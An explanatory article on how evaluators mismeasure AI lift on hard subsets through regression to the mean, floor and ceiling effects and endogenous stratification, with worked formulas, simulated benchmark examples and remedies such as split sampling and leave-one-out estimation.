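# Measuring AI lift on hard subsets: regression to the mean, floor effects and how to correct for them

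## What it means to measure lift on a hard subset

Evaluations of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare people's results with and without an AI system's help, or a new model's results with an old one's. Evaluators then often report how much results improved on the questions, or among the people, with the lowest initial scores. This improvement is the lift on the hard subset. It is easy to mismeasure because a low score is usually partly bad luck, which tends not to repeat. Scores near the bottom or top of a scale cause a separate problem, because a test that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone passes cannot register real differences.

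In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked either with access to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) or with only the internet. Ten participants from non-science backgrounds alternated between the two conditions from task to task, and 47 with science backgrounds and programming experience stayed in one. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and over 17% with them.

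The other evaluation has no human test-takers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports a test on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on them than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model is the baseline here, as unaided novices are in the biology study.

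The control is the condition without AI help, or with the old model. The treatment is the condition with AI help, or with the new model. An item is one question or task. Lift is the treatment score minus the control score, in percentage points unless another scale is named. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, unaided novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged 5.1% and aided novices averaged 27.7%, a lift of 22.6 points. Lift can also be negative. On a long virology task, the aided group scored 53.4% and the unaided group 58.2%, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

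Many safety papers prefer the word "uplift" but do not agree on its meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word assumes improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, zero or negative. The paper also finds that the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks and bad actors, while OpenAI rarely uses the term and, when it does, means a change between model versions.

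A stratum is a set of items or people grouped by difficulty or baseline skill. The hard subset is the stratum with the lowest control scores, or the one that is hardest by some other measure. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences rather than chance. It ranges from 0, where chance alone determines how the cases rank, to 1, where a second measurement would reproduce the first exactly.

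### Why evaluators look at hard cases

Easy items leave little room for a better model to score higher. On the Consensus version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both scored 95.5 out of 100. On HealthBench Hard, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 36.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.1.

Some failures are too rare to study in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy before any other safeguard acts. A random sample of 10,000 turns would contain five or six such cases. OpenAI therefore keeps a set of conversations built around cases that its existing models handled badly, and GPT-5.5 failed about 18% of the harassment items in that set. The company warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic, but the set produces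 enough failures to compare one model with the next.

Safety research is often specifically about the hard cases. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs let novices do work that used to require a trained practitioner, which can't be tested on tasks that novices already manage alone. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, unaided novices averaged 10.4%, experts without LLMs 31.0%, and novices with LLMs 41.3%. The comparison with experts is interesting because unaided novices scored so low. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) studied the same kind of question in a real laboratory, with 153 participants.

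These are good reasons to study hard tasks, but weaker reasons to study tasks that happened to score low. Problems arise when an evaluator mistakes those low-scoring tasks for hard ones.

### Dr X and the ten worst problems

*Regression Effects* (Cohen, 1995), part of a textbook on experimental methods for AI, illustrates the mistake with an imagined researcher, Dr X, who runs a program on 100 test problems and then modifies it. Dr X wants a stringent test of the modification without running another 100 trials, so he runs the new version only on the ten problems where the old one did worst.

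| Problem number | 6 | 14 | 15 | 21 | 29 | 36 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program's score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The original program averaged 2.8 on these ten problems, and the modified program averaged more than twice that. But if chance plays any role in determining scores, this comparison is unreliable, because the original program would probably also have done better on these ten problems had Dr X run it again.

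Cohen explains why by treating each score as a true value, which stays the same from run to run for a given program and problem, plus a chance value, which is drawn anew each time. If all 100 problems were equally hard for the program, the bottom ten would just be the ten unluckiest, and on a second run they should score about the same as the other ninety. Real problems differ in difficulty, so some of the bottom ten are hard, some were unlucky, and many are both. The problems are just as hard on a second run, but most of the bad luck is gone, so the bottom ten's average rises part of the way toward the overall average. The average of the top ten falls for the same reason.

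This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme first score to score nearer the average when measured again. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* gives an example in which scores depend only on chance. In it, 25 simulated people each try to predict 12 flips of a fair coin. Most get between five and eight right, and one gets ten. The best forecast for both the top and bottom scorers' next 12 flips is six correct. If a coach gave the bottom scorers a lesson in coin prediction, their scores would probably rise even though the lesson had no effect.

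The same thing happens to groups of people in training programmes. As Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* explains, participants chosen for their low scores on a first test will average closer to the population mean on a second test even if the programme does nothing. Researchers still miss this. Gelman (2018) discussed a published study that credited a programme with the gain among participants whose baseline step counts were in the lowest third.

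Regression to the mean affects current AI models too, because their answers vary from run to run, some of them a great deal. *EarthRecord* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that read satellite images, ran each of twelve models on the same 226 questions three times. The six leading models each reached a right conclusion in some runs and a wrong one in others on between 11 and 28 of the questions, and the small model GPT-6 Luna did so on 100.

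Those counts show how Dr X's procedure would affect a present-day model's score. GPT-6 Luna got about 135 of the 226 questions wrong in an average pass, and it got about 33 of those right in another pass. An evaluator who collected Luna's failures from one pass and retested the same model on them would see accuracy rise from 0% to about 25%, even though the model hadn't changed. Claude Opus 5.5, which was right on all three passes more often than any other model, would rise from 0% to about 17% on its own much shorter list of failures. So even if a model is consistent on the test as a whole, chance can play a large part in the small set of questions it fails.

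The rise Dr X saw after modifying his program may combine a real improvement with a recovery from bad luck, and he can't separate the two with his data. Cohen advises running all the problems both times or, if money allows only ten, ranking the problems by their first score and taking every tenth. This gives a fairer picture of the program's overall improvement, but it doesn't isolate improvement on the hard cases. To measure that, a researcher needs old-program scores on the hard cases other than the ones used to select them, for instance from a fresh control run.

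### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect is a loss of information when many scores sit at the lowest value the measure allows. Cohen's *Ceiling and Floor Effects* (1995) describes hypothetical cases too difficult for either human experts or Mycin, an early program that recommended treatments for infections. Both score zero, so the scores don't show which came closer to a solution. *Floor and ceiling effects* (Haqiqatkhah, 2025) describes the same problem in questionnaires, where healthy people asked about negative emotions tend to report very little, so their answers pile up at the bottom of the scale. In an AI evaluation with all-or-nothing marking, a new model that completes nine steps of a ten-step task gets the same zero as an old model that completed two.

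A ceiling effect is the same loss at the highest value, where no further gain can register. Mycin and the experts in fact each earned roughly 65% of the available marks. Their tie is informative because either side could have scored higher, which would not be true of a tie at 100%. Cohen's other example comes from Phoenix, a simulator in which a planning program sends bulldozers to contain forest fires. The old version takes about 20 hours to contain a fire, of which 19 go to noticing the fire, choosing a plan, driving there and cutting the fireline, whatever the schedule. A new scheduling method saves only 30 minutes of the total, but that is half of the one hour that better scheduling could save.

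The ceiling can also be well below the maximum score. OpenAI believes that leading models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the main version of HealthBench, although GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on it.

Floor effects and regression to the mean both appear among low scores, but they have different causes. Regression to the mean occurs only when chance affects the scores and items are selected based on those scores. A floor effect can occur without either condition, since a program that behaves identically on every run, tested on every problem in the set, will still show one if the problems are too hard. Cohen attributes floors and ceilings to poorly chosen test problems and, in *Pilot Experiments* (1995), recommends a small trial run to find them in advance. Regression to the mean makes the lift on a hard subset look too large, while a floor usually makes it look too small. More runs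 per item reduce the error from regression to the mean but not the error from a floor.

A floor effect and regression to the mean can both affect a single score, though. If the old program got zero on a problem and zero is the minimum, a rerun can only match that score or beat it. This is Cohen's first complaint against Dr X, who tested his program on problems with "nowhere to go but up". The score will rise without any improvement in the program only if chance plays a part, because a program that can never solve the problem will get zero again.

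### When the choice of cases creates lift

The artefact behind Dr X's error arises when a study uses the same noisy scores both to choose the cases and as the comparison, whether it is testing people or models. This source of false lift disappears if the scores have no noise, the cases are chosen on other grounds, or the control is measured again after the cases are chosen.

The rule applies even when participants are randomly assigned. The overall lift in the biology study is unaffected by this artefact, because Zhang and colleagues did not select questions based on the control group's failures. But if an analyst ranked the questions in such data by the control group's score and reported the lift on the bottom third, some questions would be in that third because the few people who tried them unaided happened to do worse than usual. The treated group's scores would not be lowered by the same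 chance, so the measured lift would be too large in the bottom third and, by the same reasoning, too small in the top third. The AI would seem to help most on the hardest questions even if it helped equally on all of them.

With models, the selection is often more circular because the same answers are used to choose the hard items and to score the model. If OpenAI had scored the old model on the very replies that users flagged, it would have been wrong every time, and any successor could only have looked better. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, has a milder form of this problem. Its main hard subset holds the 245 items, out of 2,092, on which at least one of the seven graders under test made a mistake, and the paper calls this subset biased by construction. An eighth grader of the same ability could well beat the other seven on those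 items, because its mistakes were not used to select them. The study therefore adds 139 items that another model made harder by editing the answers, without reference to the graders' mistakes.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) ranks its problems by difficulty using their own properties, such as whether a shortcut fails on them. The researchers fixed the hardest subset, 134 items or about a tenth of the total, before any model had answered. Model results still had some influence on the subset, because earlier results had informed the choice of the five problem families. The paper limits its findings to those five families.

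An evaluator can measure the real lift on hard cases, or check a reported figure, by working in a fixed order. The evaluator first estimates how much gain selection alone would produce, because a reported gain no bigger than that needs no further explanation. The next step is to define the strata using a measure of difficulty or skill separate from the scores used for the lift. One way to get such a measure is split sampling, which sorts cases with one part of the control data and computes lift with the rest. The evaluator then checks each stratum for floor and ceiling effects and chooses a scale, since a rise from 5% to 17% and a rise from 50% to 62% are equal in points but very different as ratios. The last step is to estimate the lift in each stratum and report it with its uncertainty.

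## Working out how much gain selection alone would produce

The selection artefact is the false lift that comes from how an evaluator chose the cases. Its size depends on the average control score, how far below that average the chosen cases fell, and how reliable the scores are. An evaluator who knows these can calculate the artefact before running the treatment.

### The formula for one case

Let x be a case's first score, m the average first score over all cases, and r the reliability. If nothing changes and the evaluator measures the same case again, the second score will on average be

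m + r(x − m)

The case keeps a fraction r of its distance from the average and loses the rest. The false lift is this second score minus the first, which simplifies to

(1 − r)(m − x)

The false lift is positive for cases that scored below average and negative for cases that scored above it. If r is 1, the false lift is zero for every case. If r is 0, every case returns all the way to m.

The formula follows from the true-plus-chance model of scores in *Regression Effects*. Two measurements of the same case share only the true value, so the covariance between them equals the variance of the true values. Dividing that covariance by the variance of the first scores gives the slope of the line that best predicts the second score from the first. This slope is true variance divided by observed variance, which is the definition of reliability, r. The chance values average zero on both occasions,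 so the line passes through the point where both scores equal m. The line is exact if the true and chance values are both normally distributed, and otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation.

The essay *Measurement Error, Regression to the Mean, and Group Differences* illustrates this with 10,000 simulated IQ scores that have a mean of 100 and a reliability of 0.80. People who score 80 on the first test average 84 on the second, and people who score 60 average 68. The false gain is twice as large for the second group because their first scores were twice as far from the mean.

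Chance matters more at the extremes, even though the simulation draws everyone's chance values from the same distribution, because sorting people by observed score also partly sorts them by luck. Among the 111 simulated people who scored exactly 80, the average chance value was −4.0. The formula describes only the average of such a group, and individual scores can move in the opposite direction from the average. Of the 31 people who scored 130 on the first test, five scored higher on the second, although the group's average fell to 124.

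### Everything below a cutoff

Evaluators rarely select cases with one exact score. They take everything below some cutoff c, such as the bottom tenth. If the observed scores follow a normal distribution, the false lift for the whole group is

(1 − r) × s × φ(z) / Φ(z)

Here s is the standard deviation of the observed scores, and z is (c − m)/s, the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations. φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of cases below the cutoff. The selected group's average lies s × φ(z)/Φ(z) below m, so this is the same formula as before with the group's average in place of x.

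The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.80 for the bottom half, 1.09 for the bottom third, 1.75 for the bottom tenth and 2.06 for the bottom twentieth. On the simulated IQ test, whose standard deviation is 15, the bottom tenth would gain 0.2 × 15 × 1.75, or about 5.3 points, from selection alone. *Regression to the mean* (Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, 2005), written for epidemiologists, is a standard source for these formulas. Barnett and colleagues note that the effect grows with measurement error and is more noticeable when researchers follow up only a subset selected on its baseline value.

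### Two hundred questions and no treatment effect

Benchmark scores are often far from normally distributed, because each question is marked right or wrong and the model answers it only a few times. The calculation is then different but no harder.

Suppose an evaluation has 200 questions and the old model answers each one five times. Each question has a true control rate, which is the share of answers the old model would get right over unlimited attempts. These rates follow a Beta(2, 6) distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and has a mean of 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. About nine questions in ten have a true rate between 5% and 52%, and none has a rate of exactly zero. The new model is identical to the old one, so the real lift is zero on every question.

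A question with true rate p has a (1 − p)⁵ chance of scoring 0 out of 5. Averaged over the Beta(2, 6) distribution, this is 7/22, or 31.8%, so about 64 of the 200 questions score zero. Among questions with k right answers out of n, the true rates follow a Beta(2 + k, 6 + n − k) distribution, whose mean is (2 + k)/(8 + n). For 0 out of 5, the mean is 2/13, or 15.4%. An evaluator who reruns the same model on these 64 questions will therefore see its accuracy rise from 0% to about 15.4%.

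| Right answers out of 5 | Expected number of questions | Control score | Expected score on new answers | Apparent lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0% | 15.4% | +15.4 |
| 1 | 64 | 20% | 23.1% | +3.1 |
| 2 | 42 | 40% | 30.8% | −9.2 |
| 3 | 21 | 60% | 38.5% | −21.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 46.2% | −33.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 53.8% | −46.2 |

The gains and losses cancel over all 200 questions, but someone who saw only this table might conclude that the new model is better at hard questions and worse at easy ones.

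The formula for one case gives exactly these figures. With a Beta(a, b) distribution and n answers per question, the reliability of a question's score is n/(n + a + b), which here is 5/13, or 0.385. The false lift at a score of zero is then 8/13 of 25 points, or 15.4. The normal-curve formula for a cutoff gives 16.1 points for the same 64 questions, which is slightly too high because the scores cluster at zero instead of following a bell curve.

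These are expected values, and a single experiment will differ somewhat. If the evaluator collects five new answers to each of the 64 questions, the false lift will fall between about 11 and 20 points in 95% of repetitions. A reported lift of 18 points on such a subset would therefore be weak evidence of improvement.

### What makes the artefact larger or smaller

Collecting more control answers per question reduces the false lift. With 20 answers each, only about 12 of the 200 questions score zero, and their expected rate on new answers is 2/28, so the false lift is 7.1 points. An evaluator who wants to keep the hard subset at 64 questions could instead take the 64 lowest scores, which would give a false lift of about 5.0 points, compared with 15.4 when each question has five answers.

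The false lift also depends on the cutoff. If the evaluator with five answers per question widens the hard subset to include questions answered correctly once out of five, the subset grows to 127 questions and the false lift drops to 9.2 points. Evaluators usually tighten the definition of "hard" to make a test more convincing, but a stricter definition means that more of the subset's low average score is due to bad luck.

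The spread of true difficulty has the largest effect on the gain from selection alone. In the next table, the average control rate for the 200 questions stays at 25% and only this spread changes.

| True control rates | Score 0 of 5 | False lift (points) | Score 0 of 20 | False lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal: Beta(20, 60) | 49 questions | 23.5 | 1 question | 20.0 |
| Moderate spread: Beta(2, 6) | 64 questions | 15.4 | 12 questions | 7.1 |
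| Mostly near 0% or 100%: Beta(0.25, 0.75) | 107 questions | 4.2 | 77 questions | 1.2 |

If the questions are nearly equal in difficulty, a score of zero is almost entirely bad luck, and nearly all of the shortfall disappears on a retest. But if most questions are either hopeless or trivial for the model, a zero usually means that the model can't answer the question.

Real benchmarks often resemble the bottom row. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, grouped models by overall accuracy and found that the spread of question-level accuracies is fitted well by a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy. When p is 25%, that is Beta(0.25, 0.75). The fit varies with ability, because stronger models have more two-peaked distributions and very weak models usually have a single peak. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions has a true rate of 25%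 on each, so the reliability is zero and the questions it happened to fail will gain the full 25 points on average when rerun.

Success rates on agent tasks can cluster even more strongly near 0% and 100%. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each, succeeding every time on 77 and never on 28. A Beta distribution with parameters of about 0.27 and 0.13 comes close to matching both counts. Under that distribution, an eight-run score has a reliability of about 0.95, and the agent's average success rate on the tasks it failed all eight times would rise only from 0 to about 3% on new runs.

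A single run is much less reliable. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) analysed repeated attempts by two older Llama models at 522 software issues (reported bugs or requested changes in real code). Differences in issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and run-to-run variation for 42%. Another 4.6% came from one model being better than the other on particular issues. If everything except the run-to-run variation is treated as stable, reliability is about 0.58 for one run and about 0.85 for the average of four. So if an evaluator selected the issues a model failed in one run and ran the same model on them again, its success rate would rise from zero to roughly 42% of its average across all the issues.

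Shi and Assunção also describe a toy example that shows where such a gain comes from. Half the issues are easy, and a model solves them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it solves them 10% of the time. After one run, 90% of the failures are on hard issues and 10% are bad runs on easy ones. A second attempt succeeds on 18% of all the failed issues, and half of those successes are on easy issues. A few easy issues can therefore produce much of the lift on a subset that is mostly hard.

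### Estimating reliability from repeated answers

All these calculations require r, and a single benchmark run isn't enough to estimate it. With one answer per question, a question the model never solves looks the same as one it solves half the time and happened to miss. Estimating r requires at least two control answers per question, and more are better.

The most direct method separates the two kinds of variance. Wang splits the total variation in scores into data variance, which reflects how much the true rates differ between questions, and prediction variance, which reflects how much the answers to a given question vary. With K answers per question, the reliability of the average score is

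data variance / (data variance + prediction variance / K)

The variance of the questions' average scores overestimates the data variance because those averages still contain luck. Wang's correction takes the variance among the K answers to each question, averages it over all questions, and divides by K − 1. Subtracting the result from the variance of the average scores gives the data variance, and adding it to the average within-question variance gives the prediction variance.

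In the 200-question example, the average scores have an expected variance of 0.0542 and the answers to a given question have an average variance of 0.1333. The correction is 0.1333/4, or 0.0333. This gives a data variance of 0.0208, a prediction variance of 0.1667 and the correct reliability of 0.385. Without the correction, the estimated reliability would be 0.67, and the evaluator would expect a false lift of about 8 points instead of 15. More questions would not help. When Wang tested the uncorrected estimate on the difference between two models, with five answers per question, its typical error was still 70% with 2,000 questions.

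Another method is to split the answers to each question at random into two halves, score each half and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, h, is the reliability of a score based on half the answers. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2h/(1 + h), converts it to the reliability of a score based on all of them. If the old model in the example gave ten answers to each question, the halves would correlate at about 0.385 and the ten-answer score would have a reliability of about 0.56. The result varies with the split, so it's best to repeat the procedure many times and take the median.

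Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured reliability by having four small open-weight models each answer 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Reliability was between 0.97 and 0.996 for scores based on all ten answers, and between 0.74 and 0.96 for scores based on a single answer. Cacioli estimates that three answers are enough to reach 0.90.

Chance explains very little when scores are highly reliable. Llama 3 averaged 37.0% with a reliability of 0.973, so a question on which it scored zero should gain only about 1 point if the same model answered it again. Yet when Cacioli compared it with Llama 3.1, low-scoring questions almost always moved up and high-scoring ones moved down. Of the 454 questions on which Llama 3 scored 20% or less, 163 improved by more than measurement error could explain and none got worse. Cacioli attributes the direction of these changes to regression toward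 the middle. But the analysis had dropped every question that both versions always failed, so any remaining question on which Llama 3 scored zero must have improved. The rest of the pattern probably reflects real differences between the two models.

The third method is to fit a beta-binomial model, which assumes that the true rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution and that the answers to each question are independent given its rate. For any a and b, the model gives the probability of seeing k right answers out of n. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and finds the a and b that make the product largest. These values give the reliability, n/(n + a + b), and the expected score on new answers to a question that had k right out of n, (a + k)/(a + b + n). The method works even if the number of answers differs from question to question.

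Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested how well this works with few answers. They allowed a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, but on 3,600 graduate-level questions with five answers each, a single Beta distribution was the preferred fit for every model. They used the fits to predict results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed, and compared the predictions with data from 80 attempts. The average error was 1.4 points. When they instead treated each question's observed success rate as its true rate, the error was 13.7 points. Doing so assumes that a model that failed a question five times will always fail it, and the same assumption leads people to mistake gains from selection for real lift.

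Such predictions are less certain when the benchmark is small. For 30 competition problems with five answers each, Tironi and colleagues calculated 95% intervals that were 25 to 30 points wide. An evaluator with so little data should calculate the false lift for a range of plausible reliabilities instead of just one.

Reliability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what short programs do, prediction variance was larger than data variance at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. A reliability figure measured at one temperature may therefore be wrong for another.

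A fresh control run can also measure the artefact directly, without modelling. *EarthRecord*'s repeated passes allow this for GPT-6 Luna, which averaged about 40% but scored about 25% on a repeat pass over questions it had just failed. Solving the formula for r gives a single-answer reliability of about 0.4. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) uses a fresh run for questions a model first got right. In its method, a larger Claude model, Opus, guides a smaller one, Haiku, and the paper checks whether the guidance spoils Haiku's right answers. Some of those answers were lucky, so Haiku was also run on the same problems again without help. It lost about as many right answers alone as with guidance, so the guidance probably didn't cause the losses.

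Estimating r is harder with human participants, because they remember the questions and can change between tests. Comparing two halves of one sitting shows how much luck affected that day's score, but misses illness, practice or anything else that differs between sittings. If the second test comes a month later, the correlation between two sittings a month apart is the better value for r. Changes between sittings can be large. *Measurement Error, Regression to the Mean, and Group Differences* cites 19 clinical trials in which some patients with depression received no treatment. Those patients improved in 14 of the trials, and the average improvement over all 19 was 0.35 standard deviations. People tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, so many improve somewhat without it.

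### Chile's 900 Schools Program

Chile's 900 Schools Program (P-900) gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, showed that conventional methods overstated the programme's effect because some of the schools that received help had just had a bad year.

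A school's average is noisy because it depends on which children happen to take the test that year, and it is noisier in small schools. As an invented example, suppose that pupils' scores within a school have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the schools' true averages have a standard deviation of 8. The reliability of a school's average is then 0.94 if 100 pupils take the test and 0.72 if only 16 do. Without any help, a school that scores 12 points below the national mean would gain, on average, 0.7 points the next time if it tests 100 pupils and 3.4 points if it tests 16.

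Comparing the chosen schools' gains with those of other schools makes the problem slightly worse. If every school tests 16 pupils and a programme with no effect picks the bottom tenth, the chosen schools' scores rise by about 4.7 points while the rest fall by about 0.5, so the programme appears to have raised scores by 5.2 points.

Chay and colleagues separated the programme's effect from the noise with a regression-discontinuity design, which compares schools just below the cutoff with schools just above it. The two groups have almost the same first score, so regression to the mean should affect them almost equally. In the invented example, a school half a point below the cutoff and one half a point above it differ in false gain by only 0.3 points. Because the false gain changes smoothly with the first score but the resources start abruptly at the cutoff, a sudden jump in gains there is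 evidence of a real effect. Chay and colleagues found a significant effect, but it was much smaller than people had believed.

The design measures the effect only on schools near the cutoff, and the weakest schools, well below it, might respond differently. It could still be useful in a study that offers AI help to everyone who scores below a set mark on a first test and so has no randomised control group.

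### When the artefact disappears

The false lift is the product of two terms, so it is negligible when either term is close to zero. One term is 1 − r, where r is the reliability of the control scores. Reliability is close to 1 when the evaluator collected many answers or when the model almost always succeeds or almost always fails on each question. How close it needs to be depends on the size of the claimed improvement. With an average control score of 40%, a reliability of 0.95 still produces 2 points of false lift on questions that scored zero, which is small compared with a 20-point improvement but not with a 3-point one.

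The other term is the distance between the chosen cases' average score and m, but only the part of that distance due to luck matters. If the selection is unrelated to the chance part of the control scores, good and bad luck will roughly cancel within the subset. Suppose experts who never saw the results choose a hard subset, and its control score is 5% when the full set averages 40%. It should still score about 5% on a second run, because its questions are hard for the model. The formula does not apply to such a subset, and subtracting a correction from its lift would remove part of the real effect.

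A randomised control group also removes the artefact if its outcomes played no part in the selection. If researchers recruit people with low scores on a first test and then randomly assign them to work with or without AI, regression to the mean will raise both groups' scores by (1 − r)(m − x) on average, so the difference between the groups on a second test estimates the effect of the AI. *Mean Reversion in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Alsan, Cawley and colleagues, 2025) reports a medical example, a programme that provided food to people with diabetes, who could join only if they had high HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The treated patients improved significantly, and a study without a control group would have attributed this to the food. But the control group also improved significantly, and the estimated effect of the programme was null.

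Recruiting people because of a high reading can also hide a real benefit, since many of them would have improved anyway. Alsan and colleagues used the patients' baseline characteristics to predict who would improve without help, and found that the patients unlikely to improve on their own did appear to benefit from the programme.

Randomisation does not give this protection if evaluators use the control group's own results to choose the hard questions. If five unaided people attempt each of 200 questions, and the questions' true success rates follow a Beta(2, 6) distribution, the questions that all five failed would show a lift of 15.4 percentage points even if the AI gave no help.

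## Grouping people by baseline skill

In most randomised trials, each person does the task either with AI or without it, so those who worked with AI have no control score on that task. An analyst who asks whether weaker people gain more therefore needs another way to identify them, one that works the same way for the treated and control groups. The four usual methods differ in how much the luck in the control scores affects the grouping.

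| What sorts people | Example | Does it create false lift? |
|---|---|---|
| A background trait | Level of education | No |
| A test taken before randomisation | A short task without AI | Not if the analyst compares treated and control people within each group |
| A prediction of the control outcome | An index built from age, education and past results | Yes, if the analyst fits the prediction to the same control outcomes that measure the lift |
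| The control outcome itself | The bottom third of scores without AI | Yes |

Grouping people by a background trait such as education avoids regression to the mean, because a bad day on the baseline test doesn't change the trait. But education is a loose measure of skill, since many people with little schooling are good at any given task. A comparison between education groups therefore doesn't directly measure how the benefit varies with skill, and may understate that variation.

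The control outcome, meaning how well a person does without AI, is the most direct measure of baseline skill but also the riskiest to use. It is available for everyone only if each person does the task both with and without AI, and sorting people by it then repeats the mistake Dr X made with his ten worst problems. If each person works in only one condition, an analyst can still compare the bottom third of the treated group with the bottom third of the control group. But these may be different sorts of people, because AI can change who ends up at the bottom. Randomisation lets the analyst estimate the average effect, but not the effect on people who would have done badly without AI.

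### A test taken before randomisation

Suppose 600 people take a test with a mean score of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.6. They all then take a second, equally hard test, and a random half of them get AI for it. The AI adds exactly 8 points to the score of each person who gets it.

The bottom third averaged 39.1 on the first test. On the second, they averaged 43.5 without AI, because of regression to the mean, and 51.5 with AI. The top third averaged 60.9 on the first test, and on the second they averaged 56.5 without AI and 64.5 with AI. Subtracting the control average from the treated average within each third gives a gain of 8 points in both. Comparing the AI users with their own earlier scores instead gives gains of 12.4 points for the bottom third and 3.6 for the top third, which makes the AI seem to help weak people more than three times as much as strong ones.

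When people are grouped by pretest score, subtracting the control group's later scores from the AI group's within each group gives a correct estimate of lift, because regression to the mean affects both and cancels. Subtracting the AI group's own pretest scores instead gives a wrong estimate, because regression to the mean remains in the difference.

An unreliable pretest puts some people in the bottom third who belong in the middle. This makes any real difference between the groups look smaller, but it doesn't create a difference where none exists. If the benefit of AI fell by 0.5 points for each extra point of lasting skill, it would appear to fall by only 0.3 points for each extra point on this test.

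If people take the baseline test after learning which group they are in, their scores may reflect how they feel about the assignment or how hard they are now trying. If so, low scorers in the treatment and control groups are no longer comparable.

### Sorting people by predicted outcomes

Many trials have no pretest of the right skill, but do record participants' age, education, experience and so on. A natural idea is to combine these into one number that predicts how each person would do without the treatment. Medical researchers often have a risk model from earlier patients that does this, and such a model is safe because it has never seen the trial's outcomes. Social scientists usually don't have one, so they build it from the trial itself:

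1. Using the control group only, fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the background characteristics.
2. Apply the fitted regression to everyone, treated and control.
3. Sort people into groups with low, middle and high predictions.
4. In each group, subtract the control average from the treated average.

Abadie, Chingos and West (2018), in *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, show that this procedure can be badly biased. The same equation sorts both groups, but it is fitted only to the control outcomes, which partly reflect luck. A control participant's unlucky result lowers the prediction for people with similar characteristics, and most of all for that participant. Treated participants' luck doesn't affect the predictions. The low group therefore ends up with unusually unlucky control participants but not unusually unlucky treated ones, which makes the effect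 look too large there and too small in the high group.

The size of the problem depends on how much weight a person's own outcome has in their prediction. In an ordinary regression, this weight averages the number of coefficients divided by the number of control participants. If the two numbers are equal, the weight is 1, so the regression reproduces every outcome exactly and the analyst is again sorting people by the control outcomes themselves. With one or two characteristics and thousands of control participants, the weight is close to zero.

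If scores are roughly normal, the false lift in the bottom third is about

1.09 × w × v / s

where w is the average own weight, v is the variance of the outcomes around their predictions, and s is the standard deviation of the predictions. Take an invented trial with 100 people working without AI and ten background characteristics. With the constant term that makes 11 coefficients, so w is 0.11. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points around their predictions and the predictions have one of 10 points, the false lift is about 4.8 points in the bottom third, with a false loss of the same size in the top third. With 1,000 control participants it would be about half a point.

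Even a small own weight can cause bias when outcomes are hard to predict, because v is then large and s is small. David McKenzie warns in the World Bank's *Endogenous stratification* that the bias can be substantial even in samples of around 1,000. Trials of AI help are often much smaller. In a trial with 153 participants, like the laboratory study of novice biologists, the own weight would be about 14% if half the participants were controls and the analyst used ten characteristics.

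Overfitting of this kind would by itself produce large effects of opposite sign in the bottom and top groups, around an average of zero. In the working paper that preceded the article, Abadie, Chingos and West (2013) describe this pattern in an evaluation of a Wisconsin grant for students from poorer families. The grant had no overall effect on whether students stayed in college. But when the evaluators sorted students by predicted persistence, the grant appeared to raise enrolment after three years by 17 percentage points in the bottom third and lower it by 15 points in the top third. It is hard to see why a grant would drive promising students out of college. The evaluators had called the result exploratory, and their next paper on the grant left it out.

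### Keeping people's outcomes out of their own predictions

The remedy is to assign each control participant to a group without using that participant's own outcome. Abadie and colleagues study two ways of doing this.

Leave-one-out estimation changes only how the analyst predicts for the control group:

1. Set one control participant aside.
2. Fit the regression on all the other control participants and use it to predict the outcome of the one set aside.
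3. Repeat this for every control participant.
4. Fit the regression once on the whole control group and use it to predict for the treated group, whose outcomes played no part in it.
5. Sort everyone by these predictions and compare treated with control in each group.

Repeated split-sample estimation is a form of split sampling:

1. Divide the control group at random into a prediction half and an estimation half.
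2. Fit the regression on the prediction half only.
3. Use it to sort the treated group and the estimation half.
4. In each group, subtract the estimation half's average from the treated average. The prediction half takes no part in this step.
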